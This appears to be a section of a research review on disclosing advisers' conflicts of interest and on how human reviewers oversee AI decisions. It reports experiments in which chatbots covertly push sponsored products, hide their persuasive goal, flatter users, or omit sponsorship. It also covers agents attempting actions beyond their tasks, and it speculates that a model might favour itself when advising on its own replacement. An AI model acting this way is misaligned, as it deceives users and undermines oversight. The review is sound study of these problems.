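A person who doesn't want to increase an adviser's income may still worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation, which Sah calls insinuation anxiety. A patient could decline to join a clinical trial for many reasons, but once the doctor has disclosed a referral fee, declining may suggest that the patient thinks the doctor is corrupt.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain measured this worry in three experiments with imagined medical visits. In the first, 112 people listened to a recording of a doctor who recommended a clinical trial. For half of them, the doctor also mentioned a referral fee from the drug's manufacturer. On five-point scales, the disclosure lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68 and raised insinuation anxiety from 2.41 to 3.13. The two groups were about equally willing to follow the advice, perhaps because the lower trust and higher anxiety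 offset each other.

The second experiment, with 785 people, compared a disclosure by the doctor, a legally required disclosure by the doctor, and a written disclosure from the clinic. All three lowered trust and made people less likely to follow the advice. Anxiety rose least when the information came from the clinic. In the third experiment, 485 university alumni heard a doctor disclose a career interest in recruiting patients. The size of the interest made little difference. A doctor who said there was nothing to gain received more trust than one who didn't mention the subject.

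The fourth experiment took place on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered 253 passengers $5 for a short survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery worth $4.72 on average. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did. The increase after disclosure came from women, 15% of whom chose the lottery without the disclosure and 47% with it. Among men, the figures were 32% and 29%. The subgroups were small, and the researchers had not predicted a difference between men and women. Following his advice cost only 28 cents on average, so the result is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

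For the same effect to occur with an AI adviser, the reviewer would have to care about offending somebody. Few people may worry about offending a lending system, but the colleague who chose it might feel accused. An officer who repeatedly overrides the system after the bank circulates the fee notice could seem to be questioning that colleague's judgement or honesty. This worry should shrink if officers can override without giving a reason or if the log doesn't identify them, although anonymous logs would make it harder to learn from overrides.

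### Distrust of good advice

In most of these experiments, the conflicted adviser gave bad advice. But a conflicted adviser may still be right, and then suspicion can do harm. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) studied this in six experiments with 1,766 people. In five of them, participants chose between two prize lotteries, one worth $17 on average and the other $13. They read the adviser's recommendation online, so nobody watched them decide.

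In the first experiment, the adviser recommended the better lottery and would earn $10 if the client took it. Clients who learned of the bonus were less likely to choose the better lottery (85%, against 93%), which is under-reliance. This happened even among clients who could see every prize and so could judge the advice for themselves. Disclosure also made clients more likely to want a different adviser, unless the adviser had given up the bonus to recommend the better lottery:

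| Recommendation | Adviser's interest | Wanted a new adviser: no disclosure | Wanted a new adviser: disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | Gains if client accepts | 14% | 33% |
| Better lottery, disclosure worded as voluntary | Gains if client accepts | 27% | 50% |
| Better lottery | Gives up bonus | 19% | 20% |
| Worse lottery | Gains if client accepts | 32% | 56% |

Sah and Feiler call the loss of trust the disclosure penalty. They attribute it to people's habit of explaining a situation by someone's character, which leads clients to wonder what kind of adviser would have such a bonus. In another experiment, clients could take a sure amount or accept whatever share of $10 their adviser had decided to leave them. After a disclosure, clients expected less from the same good adviser and would give up the share for a sure $3.13, compared with $3.69 without a disclosure.

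Clients who learned that their adviser had given up the bonus were no more willing to keep the adviser than clients who didn't know. Sah and Feiler think the penalty for the bonus arrangement cancelled out the credit for honesty. They found that the penalty was smaller when clients learned that the adviser had no control over the arrangement.

Reviewers who saw an AI system as separate from the company that made it might forgive a conflict of interest, because the system doesn't choose who pays the company. Those who saw it as the company's salesperson would have more reason to hold the conflict against it, because the company chose the arrangement. Losing people's trust matters more when they can act on their distrust. A shopper can switch to another chatbot, but a loan officer whose bank has bought one system can only override it more often.

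Most AI advice is closer to the setting of this experiment than to a face-to-face conversation with an adviser. Disclosure raised compliance in the face-to-face experiments, but lowered it or left it unchanged when people listened to a recording or read a message online. People who read an AI's recommendation alone at a screen are therefore more likely to distrust it too much than to accept it out of politeness.

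### When an interest looks like expertise

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make an adviser seem more knowledgeable. Sah and colleagues studied over 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation give similar results. Some surgeons volunteered that they were biased toward surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the other surgeons' patients. The surgeons may have differed in other ways, so the researchers showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing the surgeon. Of the men who saw a version with the disclosure, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who saw one without it. The men who saw the disclosure also trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

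In a statement taken from a real consultation, the actor said both that the surgeon was biased toward surgery and that the surgeon knew more about it than about radiation. In a related experiment, readers were more likely to follow a blog post's advice when they saw a notice that a company had paid for the post. The effect weakened when the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the notice.

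An AI system could benefit in the same way if people take its sponsor's name as a sign of specialised knowledge, as they might with a medication assistant run by a drug manufacturer. Telling a loan officer that the vendor earns a fee on every approval is less likely to have this effect, because the fee doesn't suggest that the vendor knows more about who will repay.

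## Experiments with AI systems whose interest is disclosed

Experiments with human advisers are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to an AI with a conflict of interest. This became a practical concern in January 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Researchers have since reported four large experiments in which people learned about a chatbot's sponsors, goal or bias. Disclosure halved the chatbot's influence in one experiment and had no clear effect on people's decisions in the other three.

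### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

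For one group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For three others, it had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored ones. As disclosure, one of these three groups also saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. For another, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
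|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias was scored as zero. A book chosen at random would be sponsored about 20% of the time.

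Participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47 after correction for ten comparisons). The margin of error ran from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the disclosure may have had a moderate effect. The two groups also took part in separate rounds of the experiment, the one without labels in January and the one with labels in February. Still, the chatbot clearly kept most of its influence despite the disclosure.

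Many people who saw the labels did not connect them with the chatbot's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed that a book had a sponsor but did not use this when they judged the chatbot's arguments. Participants' later choices support this explanation. They could keep their book or take $1 instead, and could change their minds after the researchers explained the study and identified the sponsored books. The share who kept the book then fell by 5.0 points in the group with labels, about as much as in the other two groups that faced persuasion, although the labels should have made what the researchers told them less surprising.

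The labels may have had so little effect because they identified the sponsored books but did not reveal that the chatbot had played down the others. The models often added caveats about the unsponsored books or described them flatly. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any praise for it did, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

Human advisers exaggerated after a disclosure in the jars-of-coins study, but the models in this experiment used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. The one difference was that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which encourages people to mistake interest for expertise, the same confusion that helped the surgeons.

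The experiment measures the chatbot's influence, but it can't show whether people relied on the chatbot too much, because choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers assigned sponsors at random, and participants kept their books at similar rates in every group.

### A fund that is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg gave each investor 100 units of play money in each of six periods. Each investor first fixed an amount x, from 15 to 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into an account that paid no interest. Investors then chose between two fund providers that tracked the same index, and this choice had a right answer. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

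An investor's final holding in the fund is

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth

Because both funds track the same index, growth is the same for both, whatever the market does. Only the fees matter:

A: (x − 2) × 0.91

B: (x − 6) × 0.97

The two funds pay the same at x = 66.7. Below that, A pays more in every possible market, and above it B does. Someone who invests 50 units, for example, gets 43.68 times the growth with A and 42.68 times the growth with B. Economists say the better fund dominates the other, because no attitude to risk could justify choosing the worse one. Investors chose x before they saw the exact fees or received any advice, so neither the fee information nor the advice could change which fund was better for them.

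Most investors could then consult an adviser. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which found the better fund in 99% of test cases when the researchers asked it neutrally. But in the experiment, the researchers instructed it to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. They presented it to some investors as a neutral AI adviser, and told others that it belonged to their bank and that another participant, who played the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Human advisers earned a commission for steering investors to a randomly chosen provider, and their investors also knew that a bonus was involved.

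Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose better fund: adviser promoted it | Chose better fund: adviser promoted the worse one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot, no disclosure | 87.2% | 34.4% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Layperson, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Financial professional, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 0.63 | 0.61 |

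The neutral chatbot lowered the share of right choices by 29 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund. The bank's chatbot lowered it by almost the same amount, despite the disclosure. The difference was 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

Choosing the other fund counts as rejecting the advice when calculating d′ and c. Investors were about equally good at telling good advice from bad (d′) with the neutral chatbot, the bank's chatbot and the laypeople. But they needed much more reason to reject a chatbot's advice than a layperson's (c). The professionals fell in between, although only 200 investors consulted one.

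Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank would gain from their choice, but not how much or from which fund. An investor who thought about this could have guessed that the bank's chatbot would recommend the fund that paid the bank. The recommendation would then be no guide to which fund was better, and the investor would need to compare the fees. Few investors seem to have questioned the advice, since the most common number of messages to the chatbot was one. The chatbot also had instructions never to mention its commitment to a provider.

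The experiment can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the bank's name, which may have made the chatbot seem more expert. The researchers also ran the groups one after another rather than at the same time. The stakes were tiny. At the experiment's exchange rate, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested all 100 units about 6 pence on average, and never more than about 9 pence on average. People may have seen no point in doing the arithmetic, and might respond differently to a notice about their pension.

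The chatbot also swayed more skilled people. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the worse one.

A disclosure that made everyone ignore the chatbot would not have helped much either. With the neutral chatbot, 87.2% of investors chose well when it promoted the better fund and 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. If each happens half the time, the average is 60.8%, compared with 63.7% for people choosing on their own. If the bank's interest matched the customer's more than about 55% of the time, customers would do better using the neutral chatbot than ignoring it.

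### A chatbot that argues for a policy

Disclosure had one clear success, in an experiment on political opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

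Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label with an intent disclosure. The card began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would defend, and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

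The AI label tests the approach of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In every group, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose a chatbot's goal.

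The researchers estimated that the intent disclosure lowered persuasion on all 60 policies. People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more in their heads. They also wrote slightly more messages than people with no disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they had not simply given up on the conversation. These results fit the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from marketing research in which people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it. However, the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that one caused the other.

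Three features of the experiment make the result harder to apply elsewhere. The card combined several pieces of information, and any of them could have produced the result. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its purpose may be enough to make people suspicious, and few companies would disclose such orders. Participants also reported their own opinions, and someone who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their mind may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

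Policy questions have no agreed correct answers against which to score participants' views. If the chatbot's facts were accurate, the disclosure may have kept some participants from learning. The experiment therefore shows that disclosure can reduce deference, but not that it helps people defer more appropriately.

The intent disclosure made participants less accepting of the methods used by the campaign they believed was behind the chatbot, and they supported stronger penalties against it. This gives campaigns a reason to disclose as little as the law allows.

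### Warnings about flattery

A chatbot's maker can also profit from sycophancy, the chatbot's telling people what they want to hear, because users tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested whether warnings protect people from sycophancy. The warnings described the chatbot's behaviour but not its maker's interest.

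The 2,610 participants had all been in a real dispute, such as one about excluding somebody. Each discussed it over eight turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw no banner, some saw one stating that the chatbot was AI, and others saw one adding that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest banner also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

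The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they found it, and their desire to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not make people significantly less convinced that they had been in the right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends.

The title somewhat overstates the results. The two warnings lowered people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below the 0.11 for objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the margin of error excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. The margins for this belief reached 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning's effect counted as negligible. The strongest warning's effect on willingness to make amends did. The experiment therefore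 does not rule out a small effect on how people judged themselves.

The warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt. Ibrahim, Cheng and their co-authors suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't address. Other possible explanations are that people assume a general warning applies to other people, or that a warning gives them a false sense that they understand the system.

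### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments can be roughly compared by dividing the effect of the disclosure in each by the effect of the chatbot without disclosure. The flattery experiment can't be included because all of its chatbots flattered.

| Experiment | What people learned | Share of influence removed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | 15% | −10% to 39% |
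| Funds | The bank would gain from their choice, but not from which fund | 3% | −24% to 29% |
| Policies | The chatbot's goal, position, method and secrecy | 54% | 35% to 73% |

For the books, the chatbot's effect is the difference between the persuasion and search-page results. For the funds, it is the 29-point fall when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, and for the policies, the full rise in support. A negative figure means that the disclosure may have increased the chatbot's influence. The margins of error ignore uncertainty in the chatbot's own effect, so they are somewhat too narrow. Even so, the difference between the policies and the other two looks larger than chance would easily produce.

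Differences in how specific the disclosure was could explain the results for both the policies and the funds. People who knew which position the chatbot would defend could discount arguments for it, while the investors knew only that the bank had an interest. This is also the only explanation with direct evidence in its favour, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned people to the AI label or the intent disclosure within one experiment.

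The book result is harder to explain this way, because the labels identified exactly which books had sponsors. But readers didn't know that the chatbot would play down the other books, which may explain the difference. An older experiment on shopping websites is consistent with this possibility. *Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust* found that disclosure raised trust in a biased recommendation system only when the system also explained its unsponsored recommendations. The experiment measured trust, so it can't show whether people made better choices.

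Disclosure might affect what people think more than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites several experiments in which disclosure changed how people rated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared. In the flattery experiment, trust fell but people's view of their dispute hardly changed, even though that view was also an opinion. Support for a policy, another opinion, did change, so a simple division between opinions and actions doesn't fit all four experiments.

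People may instead need to hold a position already before a disclosure helps them resist. The participants in the policy experiment had rated their support before the chat, so a disclosure gave them a reason to keep their original view. The readers had no favourite book in the catalogue, and most investors had never compared the two funds. This explanation also fits the earlier results on highlighted words, where people who had already answered became less willing to follow bad advice. In the flattery experiment, people had a position, but the chatbot agreed with it, so resisting the chatbot would have meant doubting themselves.

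The readers could not check the advice, because they were told not to look the books up and nobody can verify in advance whether a novel will suit them. The investors could check everything with one calculation, yet the disclosure helped them least. Being able to check advice is therefore not enough for a disclosure to help. People must also know what to check and think it is worth the effort, and the investors had only a few pence at stake.

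Asking for a comparison may help more than a warning. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues gave chatbots instructions that encouraged them to recommend sponsoring airlines' flights, which cost about twice as much as the alternative. Ten models with downloadable weights recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user's message asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. The study tested only the models, so it doesn't show whether customers would think to ask for a table.

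A price table also has limits. Both OpenAI models that Maier and colleagues tested promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials. A customer who compared payday lenders by price would still end up with an expensive loan.

Specificity seems the most likely explanation, but the lack of a prior opinion is a strong alternative. The experiments used different tasks, models and disclosures, so comparing them can't settle the question.

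### An experiment that would decide

The funds would make a good test because one is always better. Researchers could use the same chatbot throughout and randomly assign investors to see no disclosure, a notice that the bank gains from their choice, a notice that also names the fund, or a full card like the one in the policy experiment. Half the investors would get a calculator that compares the fees. Half would state a preferred fund before the chat. In every group, the chatbot would promote the better fund to some investors and the worse fund to others.

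If the full card also halved the chatbot's influence on fund choices, the difference between opinions and purchases would not explain the conflicting results. If naming the fund accounted for most of the effect, the original experiment was missing information about which choice served the bank's interest. If the notices worked only with the calculator, people need a way to act on their suspicion. If they worked only for investors who had already picked a fund, the earlier ratings may explain why disclosure worked with policies.

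The most important result would be whether the card made investors better at detection or only warier. About 175 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the chatbot's influence. Testing whether the calculator or a prior choice changes the effect of a disclosure would take more people.

Larger bonuses would also be worth testing. If choosing the wrong fund cost participants several pounds, their choices would show whether the disclosure failed because they didn't understand it or because they didn't care.

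### Whether the AI discloses its interest at all

In these experiments, the researchers knew the chatbot's goal and made sure that the disclosure reached people. On a real service, users may learn of a sponsor during the conversation only if the model mentions it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle sponsorship as assistants on a flight-booking site. The models' instructions encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

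In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer could not have discovered the sponsorship by checking those details.

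A model that rarely recommends a sponsored option may still fail to disclose the sponsorship. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight only 28% of the time, one of the lowest rates, and almost never described the sponsored option more favourably. Yet when it mentioned that option, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 left it out 89% of the time and recommended the more expensive flight in half of the cases. A missing disclosure is therefore not evidence that there is no sponsor, or that the advice favours one.

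These rates are hard to measure. When Maier and colleagues first repeated the test, they found that models hid the sponsorship only 3% of the time. But the AI judge grading the replies had also read the models' reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors but which users would not see. After the researchers fixed this, the rate rose to about 70%.

Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest may not solve the problem either. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more. Newer models may behave differently, so an operator would have to test the one it uses. A bank could avoid relying on the model by having separate software print the notice from the bank's contract with the vendor.

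Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that an intent disclosure depends on what the operator chooses to report, and they argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Users are unlikely to catch a false disclosure. In the experiment with books, the chatbot that hid its intent still led 40.7% of people to a sponsored book, nearly twice the rate for the search page, and few of them could identify what it had promoted.

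### When the AI itself has a stake

In all of these experiments, any outside interest belonged to a company, a bank or a campaign. An AI system could also have, or seem to have, a stake of its own, for example when it recommends its maker's products, advises a customer on whether to replace it, or reviews its own work. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond when an AI discloses such a stake.

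The existing results probably apply best when the disclosed interest is in selling the maker's products, since this is an ordinary commercial interest. If people already know who made the chatbot, they may learn as little from a disclosure as they did from the AI label.

An AI that reviews its own work is a less familiar case. Like the notice of the vendor's fee, a statement such as "I wrote the report I am assessing" shows only the direction in which the review may be biased. Some readers might even take the statement as a sign of expertise, because an author knows the work well.

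Replacement is a harder case because it is unclear whether a given system has any preference about being replaced. A model might disclose such a preference only because its training text contains similar statements, or it might favour itself without disclosing it. Researchers could measure this bias directly by checking whether the model recommends itself more often than its performance justifies.

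Researchers could adapt the fund experiment to test this. A chatbot would recommend either itself or a rival system for a task on which both had already been measured. All participants would see the same advice, but only some would learn that the chatbot was recommending itself. Because the better system would be known in each case, the results would show whether the disclosure helped people reject the chatbot when it was worse or only made them avoid it, even when it was better.

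## Experiments on the reviewer's role and the price of overriding

Most of the experiments so far changed what people knew about an AI's advice. Researchers have also changed what people had to do with the advice and what they had to give up to reject it. Some of the earlier work comes from aviation, where researchers studied management by consent, a form of automation in which the system proposes an action and waits for the pilot to approve it.

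In an experiment that Olson and Sarter published in 2001, 30 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control. In every scenario, either the controller's instructions set incompatible goals or the flight automation carried them out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They did worst when the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the system did more than they expected. They seem to have failed because the system gave poor feedback and its behaviour was hard to predict.

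The experiment shows that the right to refuse consent doesn't stop errors that people can't see. Because all the pilots had the same role, it doesn't show whether pilots with only a veto would have missed more of these errors.

### How the role could change overriding

The rejection rule from decision theory gives a reason to expect a difference. Let k be the trouble that rejecting an output causes the reviewer, and v the trouble that accepting it causes. Rejecting is then better for the reviewer when

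p > (c_r + k − v) ÷ (c_r + c_m)

A reviewer with a veto accepts the AI's decision by doing nothing, so v is zero, but has to click and perhaps give an explanation to stop it. A reviewer whose approval is required has to click to accept, and the loan is blocked if they do nothing. Vetoers should therefore override less than approvers, even if both are equally good at spotting errors.

Even a little effort can matter a lot to a reviewer's decision, because reviewers seldom bear the full loss from a mistake. Suppose that approving a bad loan or rejecting a good one costs the bank 100, and that rejecting a loan takes effort worth 2. An officer who counted the bank's losses in full would reject a loan if it were more than 51% likely to go bad. An officer who feels only 5% of those losses would reject it only if that likelihood were above 70%, and so would accept a loan that is 65% likely to go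 bad.

Unlike a veto, an approval role can also protect the bank from a reviewer's inattention, but only if the reviewer can leave files unsigned. Suppose the AI recommends 100 loans, of which 20 are bad, and the officer reads 60 of the files and catches half of the bad loans in them. With a veto, the officer stops 6 bad loans and the other 14 go out. With an approval role, only 6 bad loans go out because the 40 unread files stay unsigned, but 32 of those files belong to good customers. If the officer has to finish every file by evening and signs the unread ones, 14 bad loans go out, as with the veto.

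None of the experiments below compares approvers with vetoers on the same decisions. Three of them do change the reviewer's powers in other ways.

### Approving each action or setting rules first

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

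One group approved or denied every action through prompts like those coding agents show developers. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and escalated the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people supervised the agent | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared |
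|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Approved what a model escalated | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The gap of about 20 points between them and the group asked to approve every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap with the escalation group did not. The rules themselves allowed few of these actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

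The 67% approval rate partly reflects who saw the prompts, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it. This selection can't explain the lower share of actions blocked, which counts everyone. People who had written rules may have felt already protected by them, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate how many actions they blocked.

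In the escalation group, the model escalated all seven unrequested actions but only three necessary ones, so 70% of its prompts concerned something the user hadn't asked for, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. A reviewer who knew this would have needed much less evidence to reject an action. Yet people in this group approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, possibly because nobody had told them how selective the model was.

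This experiment varies the reviewer's role, but the groups differed at once in when they decided, how often, and what a model had already filtered out. Yan also assigned people at random only at first and later recruited more for the rule-writing group alone, which weakens the comparison. Nothing real was at stake, and an unrequested action can look helpful.

### Gaining and losing the right to override

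Letting people make the final decision can make them more willing to use an algorithm. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done on a maths test. They could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that they were equally accurate on average.

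When students had to hand over the decision completely, 66% preferred the model to the human source, and the share rose by 7 points when they could adjust the estimate afterwards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly found that people were more likely to do without AI altogether when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task.

The students' adjustments lowered accuracy. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to adjust the estimate by less. A reviewer who corrects mostly small errors gives little protection against the failures that oversight is supposed to catch. The students may have been unable to tell which estimates were far off, since they had only a short profile of each person.

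A company can also limit the number of overrides. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 553 workers at a large Chinese operator of vending machines, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. Some workers could not override the system, some could override it freely, and others could lower the quantity for at most two products per machine.

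| Right to override | Change in stock | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

When overrides were unlimited, workers reduced stock, but sales fell too. With the limit, they chose better products to override, and the company reduced stock without losing sales. In terms of the rejection rule, the limit added a penalty to each override, because using one left fewer for the rest of the machine. This seems to have discouraged mainly the bad overrides, particularly among experienced workers, who gained the most.

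This is the strongest evidence so far that limiting overrides can improve them, since it comes from real work and sales. Whether a limit helps probably depends on the stakes. A worker who runs out of overrides leaves a few extra drinks in a vending machine, but a loan officer with two overrides a day and three bad loans to stop would have to let one through.

### Choosing and rejecting

In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people can make inconsistent decisions because they look for reasons to go ahead when approving and reasons to stop when vetoing. In one problem, participants imagined serving on a jury deciding which of two divorced parents should get sole custody of a child. One parent was average in every respect. The other had strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of work-related travel. Half the participants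 were asked which parent should get custody, and the other half were asked which should be denied it.

For the parent with the mixed description, the share of people who awarded custody and the share who denied it added up to 119% in Shafir's experiment. They would have added up to 100% if choosing one parent were equivalent to rejecting the other. Shafir attributed the difference to compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to strengths when they choose and to weaknesses when they reject, so an option with plenty of both is chosen too often and rejected too often.

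| Parent with the mixed description | Awarded custody | Denied custody | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir's original, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same wording, 2021 | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Updated descriptions, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

The 2021 figures come from *Accentuation and compatibility*, in which Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people. They found the effect in two problems, both about lotteries, the opposite effect in two others, and no effect in the other four. An earlier test of the custody problem in many laboratories also failed to find the effect. FORRT's list of replication outcomes, *Choosing versus rejecting*, records a small effect in the opposite direction for that test.

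Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* that the descriptions were out of date. They asked people to rate each trait and found that "average working hours", once neutral, now counted in a parent's favour. They then wrote two new versions of the custody problem with up-to-date traits and got totals of 128% and 119%. That is good evidence that the effect can still occur, but weaker evidence of how often it does, because they selected the traits to have the balance of strengths and weaknesses that the theory requires.

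Under a rival explanation, called accentuation, people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options weigh more heavily when they choose. A mixed option then does well in choices if it is better overall and badly if it is worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this account, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (2024) defends it.

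The two accounts have different implications for how to word the buttons. If compatibility is right, then for an applicant with a high income and a recent missed payment, the question "Should we approve this loan?" draws the officer's attention to the income, and "Should we reject it?" draws it to the missed payment. If accentuation is right, the effect of the wording depends on whether the file is good or bad overall, so no single wording would make officers consistently stricter.

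Neither account comes from tests of AI recommendations. Participants compared two options, whereas a loan officer usually judges one file with both buttons on the screen. The problems varied only the question, not what happens if the person does nothing. A bank has little reason to expect that relabelling its buttons would improve review, though it could test the wording cheaply on files with deliberately planted errors.

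### When a correction takes work

The remaining experiments mostly keep the reviewer's role the same and change the burden of disagreeing. In some systems, that burden is extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures. When participants thought a figure was wrong, half only had to mark it, while the others also had to enter the correct one.

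People who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the groups did not differ once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. The paper's summary nonetheless stresses the missed errors. These results are mostly what the rejection rule predicts when k goes up.

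A higher threshold for objecting may not fully explain the result. The scored part of the task contained four wrong figures and three right ones, so for accuracy not to fall, the rate of needless corrections must have dropped by more than the rate of missed errors rose. Some people may have looked for the right figure and discovered that the AI's was correct. If so, the same effort that discouraged other people from objecting also slightly improved detection.

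If a bad loan costs a bank much more than a missed good one, requiring officers to fill in a form for every override could do real harm without changing the accuracy figure. Beck and colleagues raise the case of loan officers as an open question. They suggest having one person judge an output and another correct it.

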